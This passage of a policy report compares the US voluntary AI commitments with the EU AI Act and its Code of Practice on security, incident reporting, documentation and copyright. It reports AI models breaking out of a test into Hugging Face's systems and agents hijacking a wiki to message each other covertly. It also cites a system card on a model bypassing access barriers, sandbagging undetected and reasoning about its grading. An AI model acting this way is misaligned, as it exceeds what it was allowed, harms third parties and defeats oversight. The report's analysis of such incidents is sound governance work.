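| Measure | RAND | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking copies of the weights | Level 2 | Example | Standard measure |
| Bug bounties | Level 2 | Example | Standard measure, "as appropriate" |
| Outside security reviews | Level 2, mandatory | Example | Standard measure if internal expertise is inadequate |
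| Dedicated devices for weights | Level 3 | Example | Absent |
| Two independent layers of security | Level 3 | Absent | Absent |
| Confidential computing | Level 4, when available | Example, if feasible | Standard measure, "as appropriate" |
| Sandboxes around models | No counterpart in levels 1 to 3 | Example | Standard measure |

The final Code is therefore stricter than the third draft about security methods, since a company must now justify any departure from a standard measure. But its list of measures is shorter than RAND's for level 3. A company could implement all of Appendix 4 and still be unable to stop ten professionals. It would then have to do more, because the appendix is only the minimum for meeting the Security Goal.

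RAND had described the dilemma behind these revisions. A company can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and remain insecure, but a very prescriptive framework can distract it from its particular weaknesses. RAND also cautioned that its security levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, which may be one reason to prefer the final Code's looser use of them.

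The final Code also narrowed what signatories must protect. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covered "associated assets" such as training data, training code and algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to build better models. The final version's detailed confidentiality measures focus on the weights, although its general network defences give some protection to everything else. This scope is narrower than that of recital 115, which mentions algorithms and data sets.

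A later report, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, shows why the broader duty would have been hard to meet. Algorithmic insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation. According to the same report, disclosing them could in some cases lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, so the omission carries a risk.

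This second route of American influence is much better documented than the influence of the pledges. The Code's drafters named RAND as their source in one version and still cited it in the next. The Code's description of attackers could not have come from the pledge, which describes none. American developers may still have influenced the Code through RAND. Of RAND's 32 interviewees, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four more were independent experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations. RAND drew heavily on these interviews for its benchmarks, although it stresses that the experts did not all support every conclusion.

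RAND's examples of insiders are people, so the idea of treating a model as a possible insider seems to have come from elsewhere. The third version of the Code added models to cover what its drafters called "rogue internal deployment".

### Bug bounties

The fourth pledge is to reward outsiders for finding weaknesses, including "unsafe behaviors" by a model. The G7 weakened the pledge, only encouraging companies to consider such schemes. The Code lists bounties among its examples of monitoring after release, and its Appendix 4.5 makes them a standard measure for testing a company's public-facing network software.

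The appendix gives bounties more weight than the monitoring rules do. A signatory without a bounty programme has to validate its software another way and justify that alternative, unless it can argue that a bounty was not "appropriate" for reducing systemic risk. But the appendix targets different weaknesses from the pledge. A company that paid hackers for breaking into its servers, but not people who tricked its model into explaining how to make a weapon, would satisfy Appendix 4.5 but fall short of the pledge, unless its bounty programme also covered its AI systems.

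The bounty measure has several possible sources. RAND includes bounties in level 2, and software companies used them long before the pledges. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, also lobbied for them. Its *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* says that the company recommended bounties, red-teaming and vulnerability disclosure during the drafting, and claims that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne has a commercial interest in taking credit, and its account does not prove that the drafters acted on its advice. Given these other possible sources, the appearance of bounties in both texts is poor evidence that the pledge influenced the Code.

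### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the model with the broadest confirmed role was one that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI had made the pledges and signed the Code, but both deal mainly with outsiders or insiders who steal a model, rather than with models that attack another company.

The pledges required companies to do very little to contain their models. The third requires a company to protect its model weights but does not require containment. The first includes hacking and self-replication among the subjects for adversarial testing, but it applies to public releases. One could argue that an environment is not "appropriately secure", as the third pledge requires, if a model can attack another company from it. However, the pledge's stated purpose for the secure environment is to prevent an unsanctioned release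 of the weights.

It is disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that stays inside the company. Even if it does, the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) fits awkwardly, because recital 115 is mostly about protecting the model from attackers. The general duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and reduce systemic risks fits better, since the victim was a third party.

The sandbox measure in the Code comes closest to covering a model's break-in to another company's computers. Its stated objective is to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, but isolation strong enough to do that would normally also limit the model's access to other companies' computers. A break-in would therefore raise doubts about the sandbox, but it would not prove that the company had failed to follow the Code, which requires it to reduce the risk, not eliminate it. If the incident suggested that the model's systemic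 risks were unacceptable, the company would also have to reassess its Framework and examine any failure to follow it.

If a model had instead copied its own weights to an outside server, all three texts would have applied more directly, provided they covered the model. Under the pledge, people would have argued about whether the environment had been appropriately secure. Under the Code, the company would have had to report the loss to the AI Office within days, and the AI Office could have asked why the copying alert had not prevented the loss, who had access to the weights and when the company had last reviewed that access.

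## Reporting serious incidents

None of the eight pledges requires a company to tell an authority that one of its models has caused harm. The AI Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to do so, and the Code sets deadlines as short as two days. The closest American text is the second pledge, on sharing information about risks, but the EU duty comes mainly from older European law on dangerous products.

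### The information-sharing pledge and the Frontier Model Forum

Under the second pledge, companies promised to set up or join a forum that, according to the White House text, "can facilitate" the exchange of information on new capabilities and emerging threats. Because the wording is "can" rather than "will", a company could join the forum, help write its standards and still keep a particular event secret without clearly breaking its promise to "work toward" sharing information.

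Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after the pledges. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum is a non-profit industry body that develops testing methods and safety practices for the most capable models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

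The agreement is more specific than the pledge, but it is still an arrangement between competitors. Neither requires a company to report an event to an authority that can investigate it, and the pledge sets no deadline for telling anyone.

Sharing among developers does have one advantage over reporting to a regulator, in that it can happen before anyone is harmed. If a company discovers a prompt that defeats its filters, it can warn its competitors, whose filters may well fail too, and they can start repairs the same day. The EU duty applies only after harm has happened. In the Code, signatories recognise the benefits of sharing test methods and infrastructure, but they do not promise to warn each other.

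By July 2025, two years after the White House commitments, only China and the EU had adopted compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of systemic-risk models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay" (quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal). The provision does not give a number of days.

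Article 3(49) defines a serious incident. In the wording that DLA Piper (2025) reproduces, it is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

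The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them. Two companies could reasonably disagree about when damage to property becomes "serious", or how long a chain of causes "indirectly" covers.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition refers to an AI system, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. It seems more sensible to read an incident in a system as also concerning the model's provider if the model helped to cause it. A very literal reading might limit serious incidents to the firm whose product malfunctions, but that would leave Article 55(1)(c) with almost nothing to regulate, and courts usually avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. Recital 115 supports the broader reading by referring to a serious incident that "the development or use of the model causes". The *Code of Practice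 for General-Purpose AI Models* takes the same approach, requiring a signatory to report if the "involvement of their model", direct or indirect, led to the harm.

This reading works less well for stolen weights. When a thief copies a model, no AI system has malfunctioned, and there may be no harm to anyone yet. The developer could call the theft serious harm to its property, although it still has the original. The Code expressly requires signatories to report the theft of weights, but its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's own terms. A signatory could therefore argue that the Code requires more than the Act does.

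The definition also leaves out near misses, which the Code describes as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself, but they must consider near misses when assessing risks and mention them in a report if they seem connected to a serious incident.

### The Code's deadlines and reports

A provider often cannot directly see the harm its model causes. Suppose a software firm builds a tool on a systemic-risk model to help clinics calculate doses, and a patient dies after the tool gives a wrong figure. The clinic and the software firm will probably know weeks before the model's provider does. Signatories must therefore look beyond their own monitoring to sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases (Measure 9.1). They must also tell customers, users and others outside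 the company how to report an incident to it or, where a channel exists, directly to the authorities.

Once a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, Measure 9.3 gives it a limited time to send a first report:

- **two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- **five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights by an intruder or by the model itself;
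- **ten days** for a death;
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The deadlines also apply if the company only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it cannot wait for proof. It can miss them in "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

The first report must cover when the incident happened, who was harmed and how, the chain of events, which model was involved, and what evidence there is of its role. The company must also describe its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root-cause analysis can come later, explaining which of the model's outputs contributed to the incident, what inputs produced them, and which safeguards failed or were missing. If the company does not yet have some of this information, it says so in the report.

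In the clinic example, suppose the provider learns on 1 March that its model was involved in the death. It must send the first report by 11 March and an update at least every four weeks, so by 8 April and 6 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due within 60 days, by 31 July. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The provider must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

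The Code calls for companies to start collecting information before anything goes wrong, because logs may be scattered or overwritten by the time someone notices an incident. It also states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the European Commission repeated this in a reporting template published in November 2025. This may make companies less reluctant to report incidents, but it does not give them immunity, since the AI Office can still investigate what a report reveals.

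A provider that has not signed the Code must report "without undue delay" but is not bound by the Code's deadlines. In a dispute, the AI Office could still cite those deadlines as evidence of how quickly a careful provider can report.

### Where the duty came from

The European Commission had proposed incident reporting for AI in April 2021, more than two years before the pledges. Article 62 of its draft required providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days. In Article 73 of the final Act, lawmakers kept the 15-day limit and added shorter ones. The online guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* lists two days for the most severe categories and ten for a death. The Code uses the same three periods and adds the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

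The AI Act's reporting periods of two, ten and 15 days were already in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Under that regulation, manufacturers have two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. They may send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which Article 73 of the AI Act also allows.

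The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act took its definition of a serious incident almost word for word from the law on medical devices. Both texts covered an event that directly or indirectly led, "might have led or might lead" to serious harm, so near misses would have been reportable under the proposal. The final Act keeps "directly or indirectly" but drops "might have led or might lead".

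EU rules on data protection and cybersecurity are another likely source, especially for the five-day limit, which has no equivalent in Article 73 or the law on medical devices. The law firm HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) sets out their timetables. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a breach of personal data without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. NIS2, the EU directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The Code has a similar sequence of reports but allows more time. The AI Act also binds the developer whose model was involved, whereas data-protection and cybersecurity law mainly bind the organisation that suffered the breach.

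None of these precedents explains why the duty covers general-purpose models. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for such models, and the duties for foundation models that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include incident reporting. EU negotiators added the duty between then and the political agreement of December 2023, the same period in which the pledges and the G7 Code of Conduct appeared.

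The G7 text is the more likely outside influence on the EU's reporting duty. Its fourth action calls for "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among organisations that develop advanced AI. The part on information sharing resembles the second White House pledge, which does not mention incidents. The G7 also encouraged companies to keep records of reported incidents after release. The EU's drafters certainly knew the G7 text, because recital 115, which mentions the reporting duty, borrows its wording on security.

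However, the G7 did not define an incident, set a deadline or name an authority to receive reports. The EU already had all three in its own law. The G7 text may have encouraged negotiators to extend the duty to models, but it contributed little to the duty itself. They could also have extended it without prompting, since this was an obvious step once they had decided to regulate powerful models separately. The published texts do not show who proposed the extension.

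### Did the Hugging Face intrusion have to be reported?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a public statement on 21 July.

The second pledge required very little of OpenAI. It does not refer to particular models, so the limit to models beyond the current frontier does not obviously apply, and a model that attacks another company is clearly the kind of emerging risk the pledge was meant to cover. But OpenAI could have kept its promise by discussing the lessons with other developers later. It did more than the pledge required by publishing an account within days and working with Hugging Face on the investigation.

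The dispute over models that stay inside a company also affects the reporting duty under EU law. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, of the German think tank Centre for European Policy, argues that the event probably falls outside the reporting rules because of the testing exemption in Article 2(8). The argument fits the internal research prototype, which OpenAI says it never meant to release.

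This argument is weaker for the other model that OpenAI named, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for the German broadcaster DW, that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July. Digital SME, an association of small European technology firms, stresses in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore already had duties under the Act. OpenAI had made the model less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test, but it is still the same model under the Code, whose definition covers versions with few or no safeguards. The Code also requires signatories to report incidents from any stage of a model's life, including its development.

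Others have looked to Article 2(8), whose exemption for testing does not cover tests in the real world. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a closed test. It is difficult to argue that the escape was real-world testing, because the Act's definition describes a test that someone deliberately runs outside the laboratory, for the system's intended purpose. OpenAI did not plan to test anything on Hugging Face. Sol's presence on the European market is therefore a firmer basis for the duty than the escape.

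Even if the Act applied, the intrusion would be a serious incident only if it had caused one of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49). There were no reports of death or injury. Hugging Face contained the activity within days, so any disruption would be hard to call irreversible, even if a platform for sharing AI models counted as critical infrastructure. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations would depend largely on whether the models had accessed personal data. HSF Kramer reports that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to service credentials, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

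Serious harm to property is the most plausible category. The attack compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, and the company had to replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. But it is unsettled how much of this counts as harm to "property" and how much harm is needed for it to be serious. In July, HSF Kramer left the question open because it depended on consequences that were still under investigation. In October, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) took the view in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents also classes the event as an incident because it compromised infrastructure (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026), but the monitor does not apply the AI Act's legal test.

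The answer is simpler because OpenAI had also signed the Code, which requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days. A cyberattack on another company is an example of such a breach. OpenAI could have objected that the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity, but signatories must read the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and a model that breaks into another company's systems is close to the centre of that aim.

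### What the AI Office knew, and when

The five days start when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not when the attack begins. According to *OpenAI autonomous agent exploits Hugging Face data pipeline*, by the security company Rescana, the intrusion began on 11 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs on 18 and 19 July. Counting from those dates, the first report was due by 23 or 24 July, or by 2 or 3 August if the event was only serious harm to property.

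The reporting period may have started earlier. OpenAI stated that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, whereas HSF Kramer understood the company to have learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure. The deadline would have been earlier if OpenAI had suspected before 18 July that its models were attacking an outside company, but not if it had only noticed strange traffic on its own network.

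OpenAI did report the intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026. The date of the formal report is less clear. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had had a similar incident, informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public". Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public on 16 July, so the official presumably meant that OpenAI told the Commission about its role before announcing it on 21 July. If so, and if Rescana's dates are right, OpenAI contacted the Commission within the five days. That contact may have been only an informal warning, without all the information the Code requires in a first report.

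Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP and one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, gave a less favourable account. As Gao reported in August, he complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The two accounts conflict if by "the EU" he meant the Commission, but not if he meant that Parliament and the public had to rely on OpenAI's announcement. Article 55 requires a provider to inform the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, but not Parliament or the public.

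In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information because the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act covered either incident.

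### Incidents without clear harm

Two other cases involving OpenAI show how much depends on the definition of a serious incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports about 18,000 posts but notes that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. However worrying the behaviour was, it is hard to see which of the four categories in Article 3(49) would cover it.

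It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident.

In the other case, independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly. The Act's wording gives some support to that reading, because an attempted attack that causes no serious harm is at most a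 near miss.

OpenAI published further cases of unexpected model behaviour on 16 September and announced an internal framework for faster disclosure. Such voluntary disclosure is closer to the second pledge than to Article 55, and it can cover events that cause no damage. But the company chooses what to disclose and can report only what it notices. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what the agents were doing on the wiki.

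Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release, whether through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. A comparable rule for AI would remove the argument over whether a model had reached the market, but to cover the wiki incident, the definition of a serious incident would also have to include dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused serious harm.

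## Documentation and public reporting

Developers have to explain their models even when nothing has gone wrong. In the sixth White House pledge, they promise to give this explanation to the public. European law requires much more detail, but most of it goes to the AI Office and downstream providers. The public can therefore expect to learn more from the pledge than from the Code about how dangerous a new model is.

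### What the public can read

Under the sixth pledge in the White House text, companies publish a report with every significant new release within scope. The report should cover the safety evaluations they ran, limitations that affect where people should use the model, possible harms to society (such as unfair or biased output), and the results of adversarial testing. Under the first pledge, the report also covers the company's red-teaming and safety procedures. Companies may withhold findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish, which is sensible, because a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen could help someone else design one. But the sixth pledge sets no length or format, so a paragraph might be enough to cover bias.

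The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish only one document, the summary of training content, which covers the data and not the risks. For information about risks, the public depends on the Code. Its Transparency chapter merely encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. Measure 10.2 of the Safety and Security chapter goes further, but Samwald and colleagues limit it in four ways:

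- A signatory has to publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.
- It publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports, not the documents themselves.
- It removes anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.
- It can skip the summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, and the summary of its Framework if all its models are.

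The first limit matters most, because the Code does not explain when publication is necessary. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that a public summary would not reduce any risk. One could reply that outside researchers need to read a risk assessment to find mistakes in it, and that hospitals or banks need to know about a new hacking capability to prepare for it. The company first decides whether publication is necessary, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

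Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a law firm's guide to the final Code, reports that the third draft set a broader duty, expecting all signatories to publish summaries for each model, with redactions where appropriate. The final version added the exemption for similarly safe models.

The sixth pledge has no test of necessity, so a company must report on every significant release within scope. This requires more public disclosure than the Code does, but the pledge may not cover a strong model that is less capable than the current leader, which reduces the difference. The Code can also require a summary of the company's Framework, which contains its limits on acceptable risk. The pledges do not require companies to set such limits.

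Even a long public report may omit details needed to check its results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt wording or the randomness setting, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In matched reports, outside testers supplied 16.6% of these details and developers supplied none. Some of the gaps may come from the databases the researchers used rather than the original reports. Unlike the pledge, the Code calls for such details in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

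### What the AI Office can request

Providers of general-purpose models, except exempt open-source models, must keep technical documentation for the authorities. *Annex XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, which vary with the model's size and risk. They include the model's purpose, licence, architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, the computing power and the energy used. Providers of systemic-risk models must also provide detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results, their adversarial testing and, where applicable, how the software components fit together.

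Signatories of the Code can record the basic information in the Model Documentation Form, which the European Commission publishes with the Transparency chapter. The form specifies what each reader may see. The AI Office gets the most precise figures, while other readers often get a range or nothing.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
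| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Type and origin of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Measures to detect bias in data | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
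| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The authorities receive information from the form only on request. The AI Office must specify the items it wants, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Both the AI Office and the national authorities must keep the answers confidential.

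Article 53(1)(a), in the European Commission's current text, requires the documentation to include the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation", but none of the form's eight headings covers them. The provider of a model without systemic risk could therefore fill in every field and still not meet the Act's requirements. For systemic-risk models, Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter does require a detailed description of the evaluations and their results.

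Signatories of the Code must update their documentation and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 set the same period, as did the Commission's 2021 proposal for high-risk systems. This part of the Code therefore looks like ordinary European product regulation, which has long required manufacturers to keep a technical file for inspectors. The White House pledges do not require companies to keep any records.

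### What goes into a Model Report

A signatory with a systemic-risk model must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, even if the Office has not asked for it. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires. The Code does not limit this exception to European law, so an American developer could rely on American secrecy rules.

The core of the report is the company's case for going ahead (Measure 7.2). The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe how it reached the decision, including any influence from outsiders. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions later occurs, the company has to update the report, and it will find it hard to claim that the condition did not matter.

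The company then supplies its evidence (Measure 7.3), including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and an account of how it ran and scored each test. For each relevant evaluation, it adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the company from choosing flattering examples, and an official can use the samples to check whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

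Five samples are much less useful for finding rare failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that five random runs include a failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and the company must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

The report also covers the principles the model should follow, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports by outside evaluators. The company outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. Under Measure 7.5, it must tell the AI Office about discoveries that change the wider risks, such as a new way to improve models or a chain of thought that is harder for people to read.

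No developer would willingly publish all of this, because competitors would read it too. The best argument for the European approach is that a regulator that keeps documentation confidential can learn things a public report would never contain. But the public then has to trust the regulator to assess that documentation well.

A company must update the report when something materially undermines its case for going ahead. If the cause is the company's own change to the model, such as giving it new tools, the company must repeat the risk assessment and finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models on the market every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will be released within a month, or the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every risk. A company that releases a stronger model every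 few months may rarely have to write a six-month update, because each model will no longer be among its most capable when the update is due.

Companies can also deliver the report late. If the AI Office believes a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim version with its justification and any important discoveries, and take up to 15 more business days to send the rest. People could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

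### What companies that build on the model receive

The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum information for downstream providers. It includes the tasks and products the model suits, its acceptable-use policy, its licence, how it works with other software and hardware, the size and format of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. It does not include test results. Article 53(1)(b) partly makes up for this with a general requirement that the information give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own duties under the Act.

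Signatories must give downstream providers the items marked for them without waiting for a request. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, signatories have 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances. According to Freshfields, the final Code added this deadline and an emphasis on protecting trade secrets in these answers.

Annex XII lists "the architecture and number of parameters", but the form gives downstream providers only a range for the number. A signatory could argue that a range is enough, because the annex requires a "general description" and the Act protects trade secrets. This is probably right, since few customers need to know whether a model has 73 or 78 billion parameters. But it is another point on which the AI Office could still object to a company that follows the Code.

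The missing information on bias matters more. The small firm whose tool ranks job applicants learns from the form where the model's training data came from and how the provider cleaned it, but not what the provider did to detect bias. The firm can request this information because the Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and gives their makers duties of their own, but the provider might reply that its methods are a trade secret. If the sixth pledge covered the model, the firm could read about fairness and bias in the public report without asking, although that discussion might be too general to help.

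### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

OpenAI made the pledges and signed the Code, and it released its model GPT-6 Astra in the EU on 3 September 2026. The sixth pledge may no longer bind the company even morally, because the pledges were meant to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Even so, OpenAI's public report shows how the texts differ in practice.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing at length. It describes Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy. The outside testing firm Gray Swan attacked the model with instructions hidden in other material. With 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

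The card reports some unflattering results. When Astra met a warning or an access barrier in a simulated workplace, it tried to get around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Astra also has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected. On these subjects, the card gives the public roughly what the sixth pledge promised.

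The card would probably also satisfy much of Measure 10.2, which calls for high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have used the exemption for similarly safe models, because it calls Astra a significant step up in cyber capability, but it could still have argued that publication was not "necessary". OpenAI had already published a summary of its Framework under the Code. This summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, also serves as the company's framework under California's SB 53. Because the Californian law requires publication anyway, the document is weak evidence that the Code's condition makes companies publish.

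The card also overlaps with the confidential Model Report. A model's chain of thought becoming harder to monitor is close to one of the Code's examples of developments to report to the AI Office. But the two documents include examples for different purposes. On 9 September, OpenAI added extracts from Astra's reasoning to the card to illustrate cases in which the model reasoned about how its answers would be graded. These extracts help readers understand the behaviour, whereas the random samples in a Model Report help an official judge the test.

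The card gives much less detail about how OpenAI made the model. It describes the training data as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information, and explains in general terms how OpenAI's models learn to reason. The system card for the older models o3 and o4-mini at least named three broad sources of data: the public internet, partner companies, and users or human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* still gave OpenAI a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired its data.

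Anthropic published a lengthy system card for Claude Mythos 5 but did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Model Documentation Form covers all four, but the sixth pledge covers none of them, so a company can keep the pledge and still reveal almost nothing about how it built a model.

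### The copyright policy

Two of the duties in Article 53 have no counterpart in the pledges. Both mainly concern the people whose work a developer uses for training, such as authors, photographers and news publishers.

The first duty, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, is based on Directive 2019/790. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved their rights. The AI Act requires providers to identify and respect these reservations. American law has no equivalent opt-out. The legality of training there depends largely on "fair use", which courts judge case by case, and this may be one reason why the White House commitments don't address copyright.

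The Code's Copyright chapter lists practical steps for meeting the duty. Signatories put their policy in a single document and make someone responsible for it. Their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must not bypass paywalls and must avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, large-scale infringers. Signatories also take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected works unlawfully, and give rightsholders a contact and a way to complain.

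Crawlers must also follow robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website they should not visit. This works well for a newspaper that controls its own site, but a photographer whose pictures appear there cannot edit the newspaper's file. The Code therefore also requires signatories to follow other suitable machine-readable signals, including metadata attached to the work. This requirement applies once a standards body has adopted the signals, or once they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

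Developers objected to these rules even when they signed. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned in July 2025 that departing from EU copyright law or imposing requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, called the copyright part an overreach. Despite such complaints, the drafters replaced the third draft's "best efforts" language with firm commitments in the final version, according to Freshfields.

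There is also a legal objection to the territorial reach of the duty to have a copyright policy. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, says the duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. But copyright is normally territorial, so a company that does all its copying in California may never have copied anything under European law. The Act's answer, in Recital 106, is that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere. The EU can make a copyright policy a condition of selling there, but it is less clear what a policy "to comply with Union law" must say about copying that the law might not cover.

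The Code states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts. A publisher could therefore sue a company over its training even if the company had signed the copyright chapter and followed every measure in it.

### The summary of training content

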